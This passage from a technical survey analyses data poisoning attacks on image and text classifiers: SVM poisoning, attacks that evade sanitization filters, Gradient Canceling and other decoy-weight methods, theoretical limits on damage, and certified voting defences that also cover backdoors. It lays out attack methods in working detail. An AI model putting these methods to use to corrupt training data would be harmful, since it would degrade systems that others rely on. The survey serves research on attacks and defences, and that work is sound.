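Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked linear classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attacker takes an image of a 7, labels it "1" and adds it to the training set. The attacker then changes the image's pixels step by step in the direction that most raises the classifier's loss on 500 separate images, updating the classifier after each step. Because the classifier is a support vector machine, the attacker can calculate that direction exactly.

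With 100 training images, a single poisoned image (ε = 1%) raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the example runs. The mislabelled image did much less damage before the attacker optimised it. But 100 images is a very small training set, and results varied a lot between runs. When Lu and colleagues repeated this attack for their 2022 paper with the poisoning budget fixed at 3%, it did less damage as the training set grew.

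If poisons are unrestricted, a single one far enough from the other training points can change a linear model arbitrarily. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore assumed that the trainer first removes outliers. They looked for an upper bound on the damage an attack can do when all its poisons are in F, the set of examples that pass this filter.

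Their argument takes two steps. The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on test data if the model doesn't overfit, and adding the poisons' loss to it can only make the total larger. The trainer minimises that total, so the worst an attacker can do is approximately limited by

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

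An algorithm finds the allowed example with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the attack, updates the weights, and repeats. The collected examples form an actual attack, and the lowest value of the bracket during the run is an upper bound for all attacks. When the attack comes close to this bound, no other attack can do much better.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the trainer an ideal filter, which uses the true centre of each class. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (dogs and fish), none of their attacks pushed the error rate above 4%, even with ε = 30%. The ceilings were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB film reviews, an attack with ε = 3% raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. A real filter has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With ε = 30%, the attacker could shift those estimates and raise the error rate on MNIST-1-7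 to 40%.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built attacks that get past five filters, each of which removes the most unusual 5% of every class. They measured the damage under whichever filter worked best. The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine at ε = 3%. Enron is a collection of emails to classify as spam or legitimate.

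| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Error rate, no poison | Error rate, ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

On Enron, adding about 124 emails made the classifier misclassify an extra fifth of the test emails. The attacker had unusually good information, including the test set itself, and could exploit quirks of those emails. The damage to new emails might be smaller, especially because Enron has more features than training examples.

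The dataset matters a great deal. In the IMDB film reviews, each feature is the count of one word, and most words have little to do with whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that these many irrelevant features give the attacker room to build poisons that pass the filter. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also attributes the damage on IMDB to poor separation between the two classes and an unusually large effect of the poisons. So the choice of a deep network shouldn't get all the credit when it loses less accuracy on photographs than a linear model loses on film reviews.

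In one attack by Koh and colleagues that matters for later work, the attacker first chooses "decoy" weights that classify badly, then looks for poisons that make training end at those weights, rather than searching directly for the most damaging poisons. The attacker gets the decoy weights by training a model on the clean data plus many mislabelled copies of test examples. Finding the poisons is then much easier because the weights are fixed, so the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples only have to add up to zero. This attack took 27 seconds to reach a 17% error rate on Enron, while an attack based on influence functions took 286 minutes.

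Koh and colleagues also proved that two distinct poisons, one per class and each repeated many times, can have any effect on a two-class linear model that a more varied set could, provided the filter's limits have a suitable shape. Repetition even helps the attacker, because a filter that flags isolated points won't flag a tight cluster.

### Why the methods carry over badly

Each of these attacks relies on a property that deep networks lack. The attack of Biggio and colleagues and the influence functions both need the derivative of the trained weights with respect to a poison. The formula for this derivative divides by the curvature of the training loss (the factor H⁻¹) and assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped. Training a deep network usually stops at a point where the loss is nearly flat in many directions and perhaps curves downwards in some. Dividing by a curvature close to zero makes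 the predicted change in the weights huge, and dividing by a negative one gives a change in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which influence functions were inaccurate for networks.

The calculation is also slow because the older attacks build poisons one at a time, and each change to a poison changes the trained weights that the next derivative depends on. With a 3% budget on MNIST's 60,000 training images, an attacker would have to build 1,800 poisons this way.

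Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the derivative by having the attacker maximise the same training loss that the victim minimises. But the attacker can raise that loss by adding examples that are hard to fit, without making the network any worse on clean images. When Lu and colleagues tried this form of the attack on a small convolutional network, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

Decoy weights don't help the attacker much either if they come from mislabelled data. Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones (ε = 100%), and their two neural networks lost 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. Their usual rule for wrong labels relabels every 3 as a 7. Under that rule, as many 3s would have been labelled 7 as 3, and the networks should have done far worse. Either Lu and colleagues spread the wrong labels over several classes in this test or the figures are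 unreliable.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that avoids computing H⁻¹. It treats training as a limited number of gradient steps and applies the chain rule backwards through them, much as MetaPoison later did with two steps. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them by running training in reverse. The attack works on any model trained by gradient descent and can handle more than two classes.

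The attack looked effective on subsets of MNIST with 1,000 training images. On the full dataset, at ε = 3%, Lu and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of a plain neural network by 0.37 points and that of a convolutional network by 0.09 points. The attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours to compute, or about 90 days. They didn't try the attack on CIFAR-10 because it would have taken too long.

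### A game between attacker and trainer

Lu and colleagues designed their own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent, for this problem. The attack builds on the Stackelberg game described earlier, in which the attacker moves first and the victim replies by training. With J as the loss on clean held-out images, it estimates the poisons' effect on J as

$$\frac{dJ}{dP}=-\big[\nabla_P\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\theta)\big]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

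This is the influence formula again, including H⁻¹, but the attack updates its estimate throughout training instead of relying on one estimate made at the end. The algorithm takes one step to improve the poisons, trains a simulated victim for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned data, and computes a new estimate at the new weights. It repeats this cycle for 200 passes through the data. Like Koh and Liang's attack, it approximates H⁻¹∇J without building H.

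The attack makes its poisons with a second neural network, which takes a clean image and its label and returns a poisoned version. The algorithm trains this network instead of adjusting each image's pixels separately, so it can make tens of thousands of poisons at once, and making more takes no longer. The attacker first trains the network to copy its input, so the poisons start out looking like ordinary images. They keep their correct labels.

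To test the attack, Lu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on all the clean and poisoned data. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from each attack at ε = 3%. "Improved min-max" is an attack by Koh and colleagues that combines decoy weights with the method of Steinhardt and colleagues.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, no poison | Wrong labels | Improved min-max | Back-gradient | Total Gradient Descent Ascent |
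|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, plain network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | not tested | not tested | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not tested | not tested | 5.54 |

The MNIST rows are the fairest comparison between linear models and networks, because the data and the budget are the same. The older attacks that lowered logistic regression's accuracy by more than 2.5 points barely affected the networks. The new attack lowered accuracy no more than the best older one on logistic regression, but about four times as much on the plain network and twelve times as much on the convolutional one. Much of the networks' apparent resistance was therefore due to the weakness of the older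 attacks.

The convolutional network's accuracy fell by 1.11 points, which more than doubled its error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. ResNet-18's error rate also more than doubled, from 5.05% to 10.59%. Whether these losses are small depends on whether the user cares about the share of correct answers or the number of mistakes.

The attack lowered accuracy more when it accounted for the victim's response. When Lu and colleagues reversed the order of the game so that the victim moved first, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 1.11 to 0.47 percentage points. Skipping the initial training of the network that generates the poison reduced the loss to 0.41 points.

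The attacker doesn't have to know the victim's design exactly. Poisons built on the convolutional network lowered the plain network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poisons built for it, and lowered logistic regression's by 3.22 points. Poisons built on logistic regression worked less well on the two networks, lowering their accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points.

More poison helped only modestly. On ResNet-18, raising the poisoning budget from 3% to 10% increased the accuracy loss from 5.54 to 6.28 points, and using one poisoned image for every clean image increased it to 17.21. The attack took 162 hours for ResNet-18, even with the work split across eight graphics processors.

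### Choosing the bad weights first

In 2023, Lu and colleagues found a better source of decoy weights in a method called gradient-based parameter corruption. It edits a trained network's weights directly, in the direction that does the most damage, with a limit on the size of the edit. A poisoner couldn't do this to a victim's network, but could use the edited weights as a target for poisoning.

Their attack, Gradient Canceling, keeps the target weights θ_bad fixed and looks for poisons that would make the total gradient zero there, so that training stops. Write g(D) for the average gradient of the clean examples at θ_bad and g(P) for that of the poisons. The attack adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

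$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\,g(D)+\varepsilon\,g(P)\,\big\|^2$$

If the result is zero, the poisons' gradient exactly cancels the clean examples' gradient, which would otherwise move the weights away from θ_bad. The attack needs neither H⁻¹ nor a simulated victim because the weights stay fixed while the attacker computes the poisons. It leaves the poisons' labels unchanged.

Choosing θ_bad is the difficult part. Larger edits make a network less accurate, but they also make the clean examples move training away from θ_bad more strongly. The researchers made several edited networks, ran the attack on those that seemed reachable, and picked the one that lost the most accuracy on validation images. The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch.

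| Dataset and model | Loss at the target weights | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 10% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 100% | Total Gradient Descent Ascent, ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, plain network | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
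| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

With a 3% poisoning budget, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 81.22% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34's fell from 66.65% to 53.43% on TinyImageNet. These losses of more than four percentage points per point of budget are serious evidence against the claim that a small share of poison can't do much to a deep network's overall accuracy. Lu and colleagues also adapted gradient matching, the strongest earlier targeted attack on networks trained from scratch, to lower overall accuracy, but it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.01 points.

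The effect is surprisingly large, because a 3% budget is too small to cancel the gradient completely at these target weights, so the poisons can only pull training part of the way there. Even so, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by almost two thirds as much as it would have at the target weights.

The method can probably do more damage than these figures show. In another test, Lu and colleagues halved all the target weights, which left the target's accuracy the same but made its predictions less confident. Less confident weights are easier to reach, and at ε = 3% the accuracy loss rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the convolutional network and from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression.

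### Conditions behind the larger losses

With a smaller budget, the poisons need larger gradients on average. To cancel the clean gradient at ε = 3%, their average gradient must be about 33 times as long as the clean average and point the opposite way. An easy way to get a larger gradient is to make the input larger. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the input multiplied by a number that depends on the error. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on a simple regression problem with two-dimensional data, the poisons lay further from the clean points as the budget shrank.

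For images, that can mean pixel values brighter than white or darker than black. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so an attacker who posts pictures online would have to clip them to the normal range. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on MNIST. They also tested Sever, a defence that removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients. The figures below are percentage points of accuracy lost at ε = 3%.

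| MNIST model | Original poisons | Clipped poisons | Original poisons, Sever | Clipped poisons, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| Plain network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |

(The first figure differs slightly from the 22.97 in the main results.) Clipping removed about 40% to 50% of the damage. The clipped attack still lowered the convolutional network's accuracy more than five times as much as Total Gradient Descent Ascent did, so values outside the normal range explain only part of the improvement. Sever removed less of the damage from clipped poisons than from the originals, presumably because clipped poisons stand out less.

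Lu and colleagues report no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, and they don't say whether those poisons stayed within the normal range. The 13.73-point drop in accuracy for ResNet-18 may therefore depend on images that nobody could upload. If clipping reduced the drop by the same proportion as on MNIST, about 7 to 8 points would remain, still more than any earlier attack in their comparison achieved at this budget. This estimate is a guess, because colour photographs and a much deeper network could respond differently.

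A stronger defence can lower accuracy more than the attack does. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote, so that each poisoned example can influence only one vote. With 1,200 parts and a poisoning budget of 0.8%, it reduced the convolutional network's drop in accuracy from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But the vote was only 95.53% accurate on clean data, compared with 99.13% for a single network, so the undefended network would still have been more accurate after the attack.

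The attacker also needs the victim's clean training data to compute g(D) and the network's design to choose θ_bad. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may be unrealistic. They tested whether the poisons from their 2022 attack worked on other designs, but report no such test for Gradient Canceling. Letting the attacker replace clean images instead of only adding poisons mattered much less, raising the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.55 to 9.62 points.

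The least certain point is how much chance affected these results. Lu and colleagues retrained every network from the same random seed, which makes the comparison between attacks fairer but doesn't show how much the losses vary between training runs. Using the same seed could also help the attacker. If the clean network that supplied θ_bad started from that seed too, the victim's training began at the same point as the attacker's copy, and so was more likely to pass near the weights the poisons were built for. A deep network has many sets of weights that fit its data, and a victim who starts elsewhere may end at weights where the gradients don't cancel. Retraining on the same poisons with several new seeds would show how much of the 13.73-point loss remains.

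## How clean data limits what a small share of poison can do

With 3% poisoned data, Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 14 percentage points, more than the 3-point maximum that a simple argument suggests. The reasons this argument fails for real networks show what an attacker has to exploit.

### At most one error per poison

Suppose training finds the weights that make the fewest errors on N clean examples and εN poisons together. Without the poisons, it would have chosen the weights θ_c. Even if θ_c gets every poison wrong, it makes only εN more errors on the mixed set than on the clean data. The weights θ_p that training actually chooses make no more errors on the mixed set than θ_c does, so

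$$\text{errors}_D(\theta_p)\;\le\;\text{errors}_{D\cup P}(\theta_p)\;\le\;\text{errors}_{D\cup P}(\theta_c)\;\le\;\text{errors}_D(\theta_c)+\varepsilon N$$

Dividing by N shows that the error rate on the clean training data rises by at most ε. If a classifier gets 2,500 of 50,000 clean images wrong, adding 1,500 poisons can raise that number to at most 4,000, which increases the error rate from 5% to 8%. The attacker gets the full 3-point increase only if θ_c gets every poison wrong and θ_p gets every poison right.

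An attacker who replaces clean examples can do up to twice as much damage. If 1,500 of the 50,000 images are replaced, the same argument shows that the classifier can make up to 1,500 extra errors on the remaining clean images. It may also misclassify the 1,500 images that the attacker removed, because they no longer affect training. The limit is then 2λ, or 6 percentage points.

Real training minimises a loss instead of counting errors, and a single example can have a very large loss. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score for the example's own label. This loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the average loss is never below the error rate. A poison with a score of −9 has a loss of 10, and training will misclassify up to ten clean examples near the boundary to fit it. With such poisons, a 3% budget could add up to 30 percentage points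 to the limit on the error rate. The ceiling that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for linear classifiers is a limit of this kind. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* derives a simpler version from the clean classifier's average loss and the range of scores it can give to permitted poisons.

The argument also covers only clean training examples. A simple model trained on plenty of data has similar error rates on training and test data. But a deep network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which makes its error rate on the clean training data zero with or without the attack. The bound still holds in that case, but it doesn't limit how far test accuracy can fall. That depends on how much each memorised label affects the network's predictions on other inputs.

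### What an attacker can always force

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* proves a limit on how well any learner can withstand poisoning. In its model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − λ; otherwise, an attacker who knows everything about the learner chooses it freely. For almost any set of possible rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below λ/(1 − λ), which equals the poison budget ε.

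*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the proof with a single ambiguous input. Suppose one picture makes up 3% of the clean data, and two possible rules agree about everything except its label. For each genuine copy, the attacker adds one with the opposite label, so the poison equals 3% of the clean data. The training data now look the same whichever rule is true. Whichever label a learner chooses will be wrong under one of the two rules, and in that case it will misclassify 3% of the test data. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does more data if the poison keeps the same share. Jagielski and colleagues used the same kind of tie to show that some learners are always vulnerable to subgroup poisoning.

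Random labeling mistakes do far less harm than deliberate poisoning, because correct labels still outnumber them in every part of the data. Kearns and Li cite work by Angluin and Laird, who showed that some learners can cope with random wrong labels at any rate below one half.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that a learner that minimises training errors gets an error rate of about λ/(1 − λ), and that no learner with fixed answers can do better in the worst case. But this error rate is guaranteed only if the training set is large enough relative to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. A network that can fit any labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

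Blanc also proved that a learner can halve the worst-case error by randomizing its answers. In the example, it would toss a coin whenever it saw the ambiguous picture. It would then get that picture wrong half the time under either rule, for an overall error rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. The method needs a reasonable number of examples, which settles a question open since 1999.

The worst case depends on a single input that appears many times. Blanc shows that without such inputs, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomized one. Exact copies are uncommon in most photo collections, but a group of pictures that the network can't tell apart could have much the same effect.

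When the attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, the lowest worst-case error a learner can guarantee is 2λ if its answers are fixed and 1.5λ if they are random. Either figure falls to λ if the learner also has enough clean inputs from the same distribution, even without labels.

### How hard a poison can push

Neither limit establishes which weights an attacker can make training reach. Lu and colleagues (2023) calculated a minimum budget for any given target weights. Their calculation starts from the condition behind Gradient Canceling, that the poisons' gradient must cancel g, the average clean gradient at the target weights w.

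Take logistic regression with two classes, and let t be the score that w gives to an example's own label. The classifier is right when t is positive, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−t)). The inner product of w with the gradient of this loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion:

$$\langle w,\nabla\ell\rangle=\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

This is positive for a misclassified example, because larger weights make the mistake more confident. For a correctly classified example it is negative, because larger weights lower the loss. But the loss can't fall below zero, so once the classifier is confident, larger weights can lower it only slightly. The expression never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28.

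If w makes many confident mistakes on clean data, ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, so the clean data push the weights to shrink. The poisons have to push back equally hard, and each can contribute at most 0.28. The budget must therefore be at least

$$\tau=\max\left(\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{W(1/e)},\,0\right),\qquad W(1/e)\approx0.28$$

where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z.

For example, suppose the attacker wants weights that classify 80% of the clean examples correctly. Each correct example has a score of 2 and each misclassified one a score of −2. The correct examples contribute −0.238 each and the misclassified ones 1.762, so

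$$\langle w,g\rangle=0.8\times(-0.238)+0.2\times1.762\approx0.162,\qquad \tau\approx\frac{0.162}{0.278}\approx58\%$$

The attacker would need more than one poisoned example for every two clean ones. The table shows the effect of the attacker shrinking all the weights by the same factor, which leaves every predicted label unchanged.

| Scores of clean examples | Accuracy | ⟨w, g⟩ | Minimum budget τ |
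|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 80% | 0.162 | 58% |
| 1.5 or −1.5 | 80% | 0.026 | 9.5% |
| 1 or −1 | 80% | −0.069 | 0 |

The threshold therefore applies to one set of weights and doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. In the last row, any budget above zero is enough in theory, but only if the poisons can be any size. Smaller weights need larger inputs to produce the same scores, so a limit on pixel values can still block the attack. This helps explain why Gradient Canceling did more damage when Lu and colleagues halved the target weights.

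Lu and colleagues checked the formula on a small artificial dataset with two input features. They chose target weights that misclassified every example, and their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only once the budget reached τ. The limit comes from the shape of the loss, and it disappears with squared loss, which is used to predict numbers. There, a poisoned example can have an arbitrarily large effect on the weights, so any budget above zero can produce any weights.

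For deep networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because it is calculated from the last layer's gradient alone and the poisons must also cancel the gradients of all earlier layers. Lu and colleagues report thresholds of 98% for their convolutional network on MNIST and 129% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used the two-class constant because it predicted their results better, although both datasets have ten classes. The ten-class constant is about four times larger, so the theory strictly requires budgets of only about 25% and 33%.

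With poisoning budgets equal to the reported thresholds, the retrained convolutional network lost 23.77 points of accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 19.98, close to the 24.78 and 21.69 points they would have lost with the target weights. Accuracy also fell sharply at a 3% budget, far below even the lower thresholds. This is consistent with the theory because training ended at other weights that were also inaccurate.

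### Well-separated classes

The clean data also affect how much an attack can achieve. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* solves a simple case exactly. Each input is one number, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed. Training minimizes the hinge loss and sets only a cut-off and which side of it is labeled +1. The attacker can place poisoned points anywhere between −u and u, and the best attack puts them all at the two ends with the wrong labels.

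Suppose the classes are centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 3%. If u is small, the poisons only shift the cut-off, and the error rate rises from 15.9% by less than 0.1 points. Far enough out, they make the classifier swap its two sides. Each poison has a loss of 1 + u before the swap and zero after it, while the average clean loss rises from 0.40 to 2.01. Training therefore prefers the swap when

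$$0.03\,(1+u)>2.01-0.40$$

which requires u to be about 53. The error rate then jumps to 84%. If the classes are centred at −2 and 2 instead, swapping costs the clean data more, and the poisons have to be about 96 units out.

The researchers then tested four existing attacks on real datasets, using a linear support vector machine with no defence. The four did similar damage on most datasets, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. To explain this, they measured the distance between the two class averages along the direction the clean classifier uses. They divided this distance by the spread of the data in that direction, and separately by the range that allowed poison points can cover. The table shows the most damaging attack on each dataset at ε = 3%. Filtered Enron is the Enron email collection without the 3% of emails nearest the boundary.

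| Dataset | Error rate, no poison | Increase in error rate | Separation / spread | Separation / poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Census income | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
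| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The clean error rate is a poor guide to vulnerability. The attack does the most damage on filtered Enron, where the classifier makes almost no errors beforehand, and little damage on the census data, where it makes many. The two ratios are better guides, though for the census data this depends partly on calculating them only from test examples that the clean classifier gets right.

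The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation across seven datasets, and one of their tests shows its limits. Filtering outliers from Enron raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for 4s and 9s, yet the best attack still raised the error rate from 3.2% to 28.8%. In preliminary tests on neural networks, the same factors were also correlated with the damage.

### Rare cases need less poison

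These results concern average accuracy, but an attacker may care about only one input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a rule for that case. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner can usually label the input correctly. The conjecture is that for a training set of size N, an attacker who adds or removes on the order of

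$$\frac{N}{n}$$

examples can reduce any learner to chance on that input. The attacker knows the clean distribution, and the formula leaves out a constant factor.

The idea is that if n examples are enough to learn an input's correct label, about N/n poisons in a training set of N examples put one poison, on average, into each random sample of n. A more careful version compares two possible worlds in which the input has different correct labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about δN examples. If n is about 1/δ, this is about N/n examples.

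Wang and colleagues proved the rule for three simplified tasks, but it remains a conjecture in general. In one task, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the names of the k classes. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker needs about N/k poisons, roughly the size of one class. In another, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m distinct inputs, and the attacker needs only about N/m poisons, roughly the number of copies of one input. The third task has normally distributed classes.

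If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is roughly the training set size, N, divided by the number of clean examples the learner needs, then rare cases are easier to attack. Suppose a learner needs ten examples of a class to recognise it. If the class makes up 10% of the data, the learner needs about 100 examples in total, so with N = 50,000 an attack needs on the order of 500 poisoned examples. If the class makes up only 0.1%, the learner needs about 10,000 examples in total, and an attack needs only around five poisoned ones.

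A small group isn't necessarily a rare case in this sense. If many other pictures help the learner label it, as was probably true of the small CelebA subgroup in *Fragile Giants*, n is small and the dose is large. The conjecture also fits the finding that images that networks trained on clean data learn early and reliably are usually harder to attack. However, networks differ from the best possible learner, and n is rarely known. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* adds that the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of attackers who try to lower overall accuracy only by adding examples.

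### Limiting each poison to one vote

A trainer can also limit each poison's influence by design. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the voting defence that Lu and colleagues tested, the trainer splits the data into k parts and trains one network on each, so each added poison can change at most one vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding a poison doesn't move any other example. For images, Levine and Feizi's formula uses the sum of the pixel values.

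Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture, with 140 votes for "dog", 100 for "cat" and 10 for other classes. Each added poison can at most turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 poisons, "dog" still wins by 121 to 119. A twentieth could produce a tie at 120, and the rule for ties picks the class with the lower number, which is "cat" in CIFAR-10. In general, if class c gets n_c votes, the prediction can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

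$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The limit here is ⌊(140 − 101)/2⌋ = 19 added poisons. Altering an existing training picture counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part of the training data and the new version may join another, so the prediction can withstand only nine altered pictures.

This guarantee, or certificate, holds for every possible attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone doesn't fool the networks trained on clean data. The trainer counts those networks' votes on the picture with its trigger, and each poisoned example can change only one vote.

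Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added poisons, or about 0.8% of the training set. For CIFAR-10 the number was only nine, or 0.018%. Researchers typically test gradient matching with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, far more than the certificate covers. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each network can also learn from all the images without their labels. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to more than 300 changed labels.

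The main weakness is that each network is trained on only 1/k of the data, so using more parts gives more votes but makes the networks less accurate. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the training pictures more, with standard sets of random distortions. The networks then needed about half as many CIFAR-10 images to reach the same accuracy, so the trainer could use twice as many parts, and the certified number of poisons roughly doubled. On German traffic signs it more than tripled. This follows the N/n rule, since networks that need n examples each allow N/n votes. If the conjecture is true and the voting networks learn from as few examples as possible, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

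Newer certificates use random samples instead of fixed parts. A sample of 50 examples from a training set with 2% poison contains one poisoned example on average, and has a 36% chance of containing none. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each network on such a sample and also add random noise to its images, its labels or both. The noise helps hide the attacker's changes when they are small.

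In a backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could slightly alter 2% of the training images and add an equally small trigger to the test image. Rose and Oprea's method still guaranteed the correct answer for over 45% of test images. An earlier method, which adds noise but trains every network on the full dataset, gave no useful guarantee above 0.5% poison. Against an attacker who also changed labels but added no trigger, some guarantees for the same digits held up to 3.5% poison.

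These figures come from one of the easiest image tasks and apply only when the attacker makes small changes to each image. On all ten digits, allowing moderately larger changes removed nearly all the benefit of adding noise. Noisy labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The method also involved training 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Certificates for ordinary training, without votes or added noise, are less advanced. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method works only for very small linear models. Faster methods calculate a range that the weights must stay within after each training step. These methods can be used on larger networks, but the ranges may become too wide to guarantee anything. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that a successful attack exists.

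### When the clean data have no labels

All these limits depend on correctly labelled examples from the test distribution. The trainer has none in the two-domain setting that Mehra and colleagues attacked, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Popular methods look for features that classify the first, labelled domain well and make the two domains look alike. Mehra and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If h is the finished classifier, its error rate in the second domain satisfies

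$$e_2(h)\;\ge\;M-e_1(h)-D$$

where e₁ is its error rate in the first domain and D is the remaining difference between the two domains' features. M measures how often the correct labels in the two domains disagree for inputs with the same features. Training can push e₁ and D close to zero, but it can't measure M without labels from the second domain.

In one example, the positive class lies above the negative class in the first domain and below it in the second. The alignment method matches the two domains perfectly but misclassifies every input in the second. In another example, two solutions fit the available data equally well, so a little false information can decide whether training finds the one with a low error rate in the second domain or the one with a high error rate.

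Mehra and colleagues supplied such information by adding images from the second domain with wrong labels to the first domain's training data. On handwritten digits, the poisons made the networks match each class in one domain to a wrong class in the other, and the poisons' labels determined which. This mismatch is how a 10% budget could push accuracy almost to zero in some tasks. In the single-domain setting, the same budget leaves ten correctly labelled examples for every poison, but here the poisons were the only labelled examples from the second domain, with no correct labels from that domain to offset them.

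## How deep networks fit wrong labels without losing accuracy elsewhere

Because a deep network can fit every poisoned training image, its accuracy on other inputs depends on how far the effect of a wrong label spreads beyond the mislabeled image.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A small version of the Inception network still fitted all 50,000 labels with the usual training settings, and training took only a small factor longer than on the real labels. On new pictures the network was right 9.78% of the time, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

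Zhang et al. also proved that a two-layer network with 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in their Inception network.

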